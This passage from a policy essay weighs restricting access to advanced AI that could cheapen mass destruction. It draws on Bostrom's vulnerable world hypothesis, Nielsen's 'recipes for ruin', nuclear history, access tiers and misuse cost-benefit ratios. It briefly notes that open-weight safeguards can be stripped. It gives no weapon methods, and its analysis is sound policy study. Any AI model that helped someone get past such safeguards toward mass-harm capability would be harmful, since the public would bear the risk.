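# Should access to advanced AI be restricted if it makes mass destruction cheap?

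## The problem and the possible responses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make scientific and technical work much faster and cheaper. Most of that work is useful, but some of it could also help a person kill large numbers of people, for instance by making a pathogen that spreads or by attacking the computer systems that run power grids and hospitals. Until now, mass destruction has mostly required the money and staff of a state. If AI systems take over enough of the skilled work, small groups or even individuals might be able to cause it. Governments and AI companies would then have to decide who may use such systems, and on what terms.

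Knowledge or a tool is *dual use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Understanding how a virus spreads, for example, helps both vaccine designers and attackers. *Uplift* is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. A system that repeats what a search engine would have found gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its weights, the many numbers set during training (also called parameters), so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. *Safeguards* are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

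Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI as their tool. It is a different danger from AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, though the two are often discussed together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, puts biological weapons and cyberattacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The two dangers need different remedies. Making AI systems perfectly obedient would end the second but do nothing about misuse, because the systems would also obey people who want to cause harm.

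### The chain of reasoning

The physicist Michael Nielsen gives one of the fuller versions of the worry in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he addresses sceptics' replies one at a time. He writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, but his argument requires only systems that can do a good part of a skilled scientist's work. The argument has five steps, each of which could fail.

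1. AI speeds up research. Proteins are the usual example: AlphaFold 2 and its successors predict protein structure well enough to be useful in design. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that experts disagree sharply about whether the design of whole organisms will follow. The step fails if AI progress stalls, or if the slow part of science turns out to be the experiment and not the thinking.

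2. Deep knowledge is dual use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the first two without the third. Nielsen concedes that this is a rule of thumb: whether deeper understanding brings more good than bad is an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in. The step also weakens if developers can cut the dangerous part out of a model. The Arc Institute tried this with Evo 2, its model of genomes, by leaving out of the training data all viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Nielsen thinks that further training would easily undo the omission.

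3. The money, skill and people needed for mass harm fall. On Nielsen's reckoning the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, at the price of a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, and by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors. (How far the price can fall is the subject of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis".) Against this, an answer on a screen is not a weapon. Laboratory skill, equipment and materials may stay hard to get, and if the information was in the library all along, the uplift is small.

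4. More actors can cause it. This follows only if the capability reaches them and still works when it does. AI companies can refuse requests or choose their customers, firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens, police can watch for preparations, and better defences can turn a would-be catastrophe into a contained outbreak. Nielsen calls this the best of the sceptical replies. His doubt is about speed: institutions may adapt too slowly if capabilities arrive in a jump.

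5. A few of them want to. The standard evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training, and it ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. The step would fail if such people were so rare, or so disorganised, that wider access to weapons made no practical difference.

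Aum's history supports both sides. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, which shows that some people would attempt mass destruction. But the cult was rich and educated and wanted the end of the world, and it got nowhere near it. Nielsen takes this as a warning that AI may make such people more competent, while a sceptic can take it as evidence that the practical work is hard. Which reading is right depends on the third step, which the cult's history cannot settle.

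The last two steps of the argument multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting mass murder in a given year, independently of the others. If *N* people are capable, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*. This is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand capable people and 63 per cent for a million, even though each person's chance of making an attempt is the same. The argument therefore holds even if very few people would attempt mass murder, and someone who accepts the earlier steps has a strong reason to keep *N* small. The formula leaves out how many attempts would succeed.

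### The nuclear comparison

Knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons has spread, but the capability to build them mostly has not. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, hired three physicists fresh from their doctorates, with no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified information. The work took three person-years, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

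The public learned of the problem a decade later, through Ted Taylor, who had designed fission bombs at Los Alamos in the 1950s. Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe ...". McPhee's book about him, *The Curve of Binding Energy*, came out in 1974. According to TIME's review that year, *Bombs in Gilead?*, the book argued that one fairly skilled technician with stolen uranium or plutonium could build a working weapon. In 1975, GBH's *The Plutonium Connection*, an episode of the public television science series *NOVA*, examined how easy it would be to design a bomb from unclassified sources.

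John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as an average physics student or worse, read McPhee's book for a seminar and set out to prove Taylor right. In 1976 he handed in a bomb design drawn from public material, and his adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was far too rough for anyone to say whether it would explode, but that he was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. The press called Phillips "the A-Bomb Kid", and according to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, the public finally grasped that there were no nuclear secrets left. Pakistan asked Phillips for a copy of the design, and he declined.

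He lacked plutonium. The physicist Higinbotham, in *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile* (*Physics Today*, 1974), thought Taylor had largely refuted the claim that a dissident group could not build a weapon once it had the material. He thought motive and consequences were still open to argument. He also thought that better protection of the material could reduce the threat to a very low level, and would cost electricity users less than the recent rise in the price of oil. No such homemade bomb has gone off in the half-century since, and Nielsen suggests that this is perhaps because fissile material is scarce.

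"Scarce" needs qualification. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), puts the world's stock at about 1,810 metric tons, of which 1,240 are highly enriched uranium and 570 are separated plutonium. It lists only about 8 tons of the uranium and 165 tons of the plutonium, less than a tenth of the total, as under international safeguards or monitoring. Nuclear-armed states hold almost all of the rest and guard it themselves. The nuclear barrier therefore depends on a few governments keeping custody of a substance that is very hard to make, since each new bomb needs its own supply. McPhee thought in 1974 that the substance was easy to steal, which suggests that the barrier depends partly on policy as well as physics.

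Dangerous knowledge has none of these properties. It weighs nothing, and anyone who shares it still has it. If AI supplies that knowledge, what could be controlled the way plutonium is?

The most popular candidate is the specialised chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and propose that states track high-end chips and stop their smuggling to "rogue actors". The analogy has some substance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens a chip to a single centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because in both industries one key input is difficult to produce and regulators could in principle follow it along the supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect uranium. More importantly, controlling chips limits who can *train* a frontier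 model. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips, and the model is a file that can be copied.

The weights are therefore the second candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect them as states protect other sensitive information. But unlike plutonium, weights can be copied any number of times, and a stolen or published copy works as well as the original. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that training data and algorithmic secrets are also worth guarding, and warns that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

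The remaining candidate is the physical supplies an attacker still needs after getting good advice from an AI. For a biological weapon, these include laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Restricting access to them could partly repeat the nuclear pattern, in which knowledge is widespread but materials are guarded. This would help much less against cyberattacks, where the attacker needs a computer and an internet connection. No single substitute for fissile material covers every kind of mass harm, and the existing ones are harder to control than fissile material.

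### Degrees of access

Access to an AI model comes in degrees, though people often argue as if a model were either open or closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this a false dichotomy, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels from "fully closed" to "fully open". Five are enough for discussing misuse. They differ in who gets the dangerous capability and in what the developer can still do after discovering a mistake.

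| Degree of access | Who can use the dangerous capability | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing; copies are beyond recall |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who gets past the safeguards | Monitor use, tighten filters, close accounts |
| Trusted access | Verified users, such as vetted laboratories | The same, knowing who the users are |
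| Use only inside the developer or a government | Staff, and anyone who steals the weights | Restrict staff access, improve security |
| Not building the system | Nobody, until someone else builds it | Reconsider |

The largest drop is between the first two rows. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that a developer cannot undo an open release even if severe harms start to appear, and that users can strip out the safeguards or restore abilities the developer removed. A hosted service keeps the weights on the developer's own computers. This is usually called *structured access*, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The developer provides capabilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor users and revoke permission.

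*Trusted access* means giving verified users capabilities that the developer withholds from the general public, as with the restricted models of 2026. One system can belong in two rows at once, since the public may get a version that refuses advanced questions about viruses while a vaccine laboratory gets one that answers them. The developer then restricts a capability and keeps the rest of the model generally available.

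Each move down the table has drawbacks. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: a malicious person gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Measures at the first stage are the least targeted. A filter against all text about violence also blocks novelists, whereas prosecution affects only the offender. They call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and prefer to intervene at the later stages wherever that is enough. It might not be enough for a pandemic, since the threat of punishment deters few people who hope to end the world. Solaiman adds that restricting a powerful system to fewer people gives those people more power, a problem that grows toward the bottom of the table.

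### Four answers and four disputed questions

There are four main responses. The first is *nonproliferation*, which limits who may use dangerous capabilities so that they don't spread to more actors. The second is a more drastic version of this, which puts the most dangerous systems under a single controller, whether a government, an international body or one company. The third is to build *resilience*, society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tool the attacker uses. The fourth is to keep access broad, which supporters justify by arguing that defenders and ordinary users need these systems too and that gatekeepers are themselves a danger. Many people combine these responses, which are compatible up to a point, but supporters of different responses disagree on four questions. How far has AI lowered the barrier to mass harm? Can defence keep pace with attack?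 How long can a restriction last before rivals, theft or cheaper computing undermine it? Who controls access, and to whom do they answer?

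## The argument that civilization is vulnerable by default

Nuclear weapons are hard to build because fissile material is hard to make, which is a lucky fact about physics. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had been easy to make, and whether some future invention might be just as destructive as nuclear weapons and much easier to build.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

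The fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball is only weakly reassuring. Earlier inventors could reach only the part of the urn that their tools allowed, and a civilization that had drawn a black ball would not be around to record it. Bostrom also admits that the urn metaphor is too simple. One discovery tends to lead to others, and inventors often get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it, so they can sometimes stop.

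### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This irritated him, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb based on it takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough, and describes how Szilard would have tried to contain the discovery.

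Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. They won't stop unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the discovery. Suppose he and Einstein nevertheless persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, and the Supreme Court lets the ban stand. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled doctoral students wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out, and some of those show off by telling a colleague. Somebody else publishes it in protest against the ban. Even if no American leaks anything, physicists abroad make the same discovery.

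The remaining option is to control the materials. No government could abolish metal, but after a few cities were destroyed it might ban glass-making and seize batteries, and people would hide some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, society survives under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass, and police summarily execute anyone who has the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb, and the danger returns when somebody relearns how to make sheet glass.

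The story supports the claim that if such a technology existed, present institutions could not contain it, because they depend on dangerous things being difficult to do. Secrecy and law did not keep real nuclear weapons from spreading to nine states, and the scarcity of fissile material is a large part of why they have not spread to anyone else. None of this is evidence that such a technology exists.

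### What exactly the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which has three features.

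1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Every state tries to prevent murder, and murders still happen.

2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve common problems when their vital security interests are at stake.

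3. Motives vary. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be roughly 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. By comparison, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he thought a catastrophe well short of it would justify drastic changes in how people are governed.

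Bostrom's bar for calling a world "vulnerable" is still very high. A weapon that killed ten million people would be far worse than any terrorist attack in history, but a world in which that happened once would not meet it. So a person can reject the vulnerable world hypothesis and still want to keep such weapons away from most people.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom's general remedies are far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance. A vulnerability can also end without these measures if someone develops an affordable protection. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

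### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's type 1, "easy nukes", is the one that bears most directly on access to AI. A type 1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it needs to be. He compares three imaginary cases:

- Anybody can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This clearly counts.
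- Five semi-skilled people can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. This might not count, since most cities would probably survive, though a group like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous.
- Five semi-skilled people can, in a year, make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. This counts, because one success is enough, and Bostrom expects that some group would manage it within a few years.

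Kitchen-sink bombs could destroy civilization if hundreds of people who have never met each destroyed a city. The biological agent could do it in a single release, so restrictions on it have to be more effective. Suppose that 300 groups would attack and that controls stop 99 percent of them. If the groups use bombs, three cities are lost, which is horrific but falls short of devastation. If they use the biological agent, three releases still occur, and one is enough to destroy civilization.

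The remaining types don't depend on unusual people. In type 2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. Had each superpower been able to track the other's missile submarines during the Cold War, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear alone could have started the war. In type 2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that today's emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. In type 0, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. (The name comes from a physics experiment that, in the story, converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.)

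Limiting who may use a technology helps mainly with type 1. It would do little to prevent a safe first strike (type 2a), because that danger comes from governments, which would keep their access under almost any scheme. Background checks would not screen out the people who cause a type 0 accident. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might produce a type 2a vulnerability. If it does, a policy that took dangerous AI away from individuals but left it with rival states could reduce the type 1 vulnerability while leaving the type 2a vulnerability unchanged or making it worse.

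### How many people, and how likely each is to attack

The case for type 1 depends on large numbers. For a person picked at random, Bostrom thinks, there is some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. If *N* people have the means and each attacks with probability *p* in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is, as before, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, since (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all of them refrain. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

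| People with the means (*N*) | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | practically certain |

When the expected number of attacks is well below one, cutting *N* to a tenth cuts the yearly risk to about a tenth. Once the expected number is large, modest cuts barely reduce the risk. With half a million capable people instead of a million, the chance of an attack is still above 99 per cent. The last column shows that holding *N* at 10,000 only delays an attack, unless something else improves in the meantime.

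The formula is exact only under assumptions that the real world would break.

The table assumes that people act independently, but one attack may inspire others. Bostrom expects that after the first city was destroyed, the idea would be familiar everywhere. Copying doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but it increases the number that follow. Nobody knows *p*, and this uncertainty lowers the chance that any attack happens. Much of the near-certainty in the table's last row comes from treating *p* as known. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 50,000 or practically zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with a million capable people the chance of an attack drops from near-certainty to about 50 per cent.

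*N* should count only people who could carry out an attack, and *p* should be the rate among them, which may be lower than in the general public. Nielsen notes in his 2025 essay that people who have tried to bring about the apocalypse have often been mentally ill and not very competent. If *p* were a tenth as high, the yearly risk for a million people would fall to 63 per cent. But if AI supplies the missing competence, *N* rises, and *p* may rise too, because the newly capable would include people who had been too disorganised to carry out an attack.

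The formula gives the chance of an attempt, which may fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then *ps* replaces *p*. With *s* at 1 in 100, a million capable people produce a 9.5 per cent yearly chance of a successful attack, the same as 10,000 people whose attempts always succeed. Under this formula, a defence that defeats 99 attacks in 100 lowers the risk as much as a restriction that keeps out 99 users in 100.

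Bostrom's calculation of how much restrictions would help is more discouraging. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, from the average person becoming able to kill a million people to becoming able to kill everyone. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing attackers removes only about 7.5 percentage points of the risk (the logarithm of 2, divided by 4). Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 per cent. The same holds for halving the number of people with access. A hundredfold cut would remove about half of the risk, so on these assumptions only a drastic restriction would reduce the risk much.

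### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Bostrom's argument concerns technology in general, and Nielsen connects it to AI in a series of essays. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe by which a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could destroy the world without arousing suspicion. He calls such a thing a *recipe for ruin*.

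The oracle example separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a recipe for mass destruction exists, and whether an AI could find it. The first depends on physics and present-day technology, not on AI, so a reader who thinks talk of godlike machines is silly still needs a view on it.

One reply is that if such things were possible, they would have happened already. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* features Ice-9, a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9. Water molecules in the oceans have been rearranging for billions of years without forming it. Nielsen finds this only partly comforting, because molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have arisen by chance, while somebody who understood water well would look in the right places. He doesn't think Ice-9 is likely, but he argues that nature's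 failure to produce something by chance is weak evidence that a designer couldn't make it. Something a little like Ice-9 did occur about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria evolved modern photosynthesis and released oxygen that very likely poisoned much of the life then existing.

Nielsen's 2026 essay *Which Future?* opens with Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes was inert. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and the fallout reached more than a thousand people. For Nielsen, the test shows that nature contains destructive possibilities that outstanding scientists can miss. Bostrom uses the same test to illustrate type 0. Physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the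 atmosphere, and it was lucky that their mistake was about the lithium instead. Castle Bravo is good evidence that a technology can surprise its makers, but poor evidence that mass destruction can be easy, because the surprise only enlarged a bomb that was already very large and took a state weapons programme to build.

Nielsen sees four things that might save us from recipes for ruin. The recipes may not exist, AI may be unable to find them, safeguards may keep people from learning them, or nobody able to use one may want to. Any one of these would be enough, but he has strong doubts about all four.

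In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says his doubts on the first two are mostly intuition. He observes that physicists and chemists find such recipes more plausible than economists do because they have seen how much can follow unexpectedly from simple laws, though he grants that physicists and chemists have a poor feel for scarcity. He also concedes that AI can't replace every experiment with reasoning. Even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would not reveal how the human body works, since that depends on accidents of evolution that somebody has to observe. This need for observation is a real limit in biology, where the most discussed threats come from, but less of one in fields that already have accurate theories.

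#### Why obedience is not enough

An AI that obeys its users would also obey a doomsday cult, so one proposed fix is to build an AI that obeys its developer instead and refuses dangerous requests. Nielsen replies that this may work for one system but has to work for all of them. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear engineering goal, but which truths are too dangerous to reveal is a matter of opinion. Armies, open-source groups and foreign governments will set different limits, often using the same training methods that taught the developer's AI to refuse dangerous requests.

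Nielsen also argues that much alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) increases the danger. Training from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a commercial product, and its success set off a race. Paul Christiano, who developed the technique, has discussed this criticism in an essay that Nielsen finds thoughtful but unconvincing.

The claim about refusals depends on how many developers there are. If only a handful of companies could build such systems, and all of them refused dangerous requests and kept their models from being stolen, the refusals would work. Nielsen allows for one such exception, in which a single organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance", and he doesn't welcome it. How much an AI's refusals help therefore depends on how quickly other people can build or obtain an AI that doesn't refuse.

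#### A question of degree

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. Most positions lie between the two. By 2026, Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time.

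How vulnerable a civilization is depends on its circumstances and defenses as well as on physics. A pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that has immunity. A missile is less dangerous if a shield against it already exists. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would think the idea absurd, until they understood enough chemistry for anyone to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. On Earth, fire is manageable partly because of the atmosphere and partly because of building codes and fire brigades.

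A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable to many dangers after they appear. The exceptions are what he calls *dominant* recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have built. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks that implausible, but he takes self-replicating machines or organisms seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe is to stop people from finding or using it. The right balance between restricting access and building defences therefore depends partly on how many future dangers are dominant, which nobody knows.

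### Mirror life

There is at least one serious candidate that scientists identified before anyone had made it. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary bacterium with every molecule reversed. Some scientists believe that immune defences would fail to recognise it, so that it could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Researchers were pursuing basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity until, as Nielsen recounts, many of them joined in an article in *Science* that explained the danger, and publicly gave up the work. (The article is by Adamala and colleagues, 2024.)

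The case partly supports Bostrom. Capable, well-meaning people were working towards a possible catastrophe without having noticed it, which is how a type 0 accident would begin. But the case also counts against the gloomier versions of his argument, because the researchers recognised the danger in time and stopped without a world government or universal surveillance.

The researchers could stop because few people could do the work and those few had reputations to lose. Appeals to conscience will not stop a cult, and although cults now lack the skills to build a mirror bacterium, AI could change that. The researchers also faced Szilard's dilemma, because explaining why the work should end meant telling the world that it might be catastrophic. Nielsen describes this as a general difficulty for anyone arguing that a recipe for ruin exists, since the most convincing argument would be the recipe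 itself.

### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft and hacking, but says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage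 that small actors do.

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and a great deal of money, yet it killed only dozens of people. Its record is the best empirical objection to the hypothesis that civilization is vulnerable by default.

A defender can answer that a black ball would not show up as a trend. Nobody in 1935 could have predicted Hiroshima from the trend in explosives. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. But a hypothesis that no trend could count against is very hard to test. Nielsen accepts that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, and thinks that evidence from fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can only make it more or less plausible.

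Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests a better answer. The cost of starting a weapons programme keeps mass destruction out of reach of small groups, even though each unit of destruction is cheap once the programme exists. Nielsen calculates that the B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion. Part of the starting cost is skilled labour, which AI might replace, and part is material such as plutonium, which it would not. The lack of a trend that Hanson points to comes from a period when expertise was always scarce, so it doesn't show what happens when AI makes expertise widely available. It does leave the burden of proof on those who predict a break with the past. Direct measurements of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities would be better evidence than either side's historical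 arguments.

### Does anybody want to do it?

A second objection is that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so it should be enough to watch the few who do. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. He offers no data for the figure. The nearest thing he has to evidence is malicious hacking, where anonymous extortionists have shut down city services, but he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

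Nielsen answers differently, arguing that many people want power over others and that competition for it would push them towards the most destructive tools. In his 2026 essay, he adds that states have built threats of total destruction into their strategies, as with the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for retaliating after the country's leaders were dead. These examples are real, but they concern rulers and rival states, so they support type 2a more than type 1. They do little to show that a lone user of a powerful AI would be dangerous. That claim still depends on the small number *p*, for which nobody has a good estimate.

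Nielsen acknowledges that history is also somewhat reassuring. People in 5000 BCE would have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but their descendants developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. Still, he thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough as AI advances.

### The danger of the cure

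Hanson also fears that reasoning from unlikely catastrophes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that supports more governance, there may be another that supports less, and weighing the two is very hard. Bostrom writes almost nothing in his paper about the dangers of stronger governance, on the ground that people already know them. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new benefits of governance in the far future should look just as hard for new harms. He adds that policymakers handled extreme nanotechnology scenarios badly.

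Bostrom concedes more here than his critics sometimes suggest. He briefly lists the dangers, including despots whom nobody can overthrow and a world government that falls permanently into the wrong hands, and he doesn't judge whether they outweigh the benefits. But he argues against waiting until a black ball is in plain view, because international agreements can take decades and a vulnerability might leave only days to respond. That is a fair argument for preparing early, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point, because powers that a government acquires as a precaution remain dangerous even if the black ball never comes.

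Narrower measures avoid some of this difficulty. Bostrom recommends several as a prudent start, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer scrutiny of biotechnology customers. He warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last. He thinks screening is most useful in the first years after a dangerous technology appears, when only specialists with the right equipment can exploit it, and before it becomes easy enough for everyone else.

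## The case for limiting who can use dangerous capabilities

The moderate case for restricting AI starts from the fact that very few people ever need advice on making a virus more transmissible or breaking into somebody else's network. A developer can withhold a few abilities that would be disastrous if misused and leave nearly all of a model open to everyone, including ordinary biology and programming. Most users would never notice, and the public would be safer from a *tail risk*, an event that is unlikely in any given year but so destructive that it accounts for much of the expected harm.

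The few people who need such help could still get it by showing who they are. In TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Hendrycks says that a researcher in MIT's biology department should be able to ask how to manipulate deadly viruses, but not "random people who made an account a second ago". AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* recommends a similar two-tier system. By default, filters would block detailed instructions for manipulating pathogens on the US government's list of select agents, and only people with a genuine need would get expert-level help. The aim is to make attacks harder, not impossible. The argument requires only that some abilities do more harm than good when anyone can use them anonymously.

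### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restricting a capability is only one way to prevent misuse, and often not the best one. A company could stop its model from writing fraudulent emails, but a mail provider could also filter them out, and the police could arrest the sender. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the "Misuse Chain". They prefer the later steps because whoever intervenes then knows more about what the person is doing. Most law enforcement also intervenes late. Exceptions include controls on chemicals that people can turn into weapons, and software that stops commercial drones at certain boundaries.

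Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities is most justified when the possible harm is very large, when later measures would not be enough, and when the restriction can spare legitimate users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Nobody can reliably defend a city against them, and threatening retaliation is itself dangerous, so governments try to keep others from getting them.

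Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the benefits it destroys. The "Value Ratio" is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The "Targetedness Ratio" is the share of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the share of the legitimate value that it removes. (The paper inverts this second ratio in one place, but its formula uses the version given here.) If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the legitimate value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

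As an invented example, suppose honest users ask a million questions a year about advanced virology and each answer is worth $50 to them, for a total of $50 million. Ten malicious people also ask. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the answer to cause a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion and the Value Ratio is 20. If the chance is only 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is $1 million and the ratio is 0.02.

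| Restriction | Chance that a malicious user succeeds | Value Ratio | Targetedness Ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question on the subject | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Filter that stops 90% of misuse and 5% of honest use | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 360 |
| The same filter | 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 18 | 0.36 |
| The same filter with exemptions for verified researchers, so that it stops only 0.5% of honest use | 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 180 | 3.6 |

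Even a crude ban is justified if the danger is great enough. An ordinary filter does more harm than good when the danger is small, but trusted access can still make a restriction worthwhile. The last row optimistically assumes that none of the ten malicious users gets in through the exemptions. The result also depends heavily on how much the AI's answer would help an attacker.

#### Toxins and fraudulent emails

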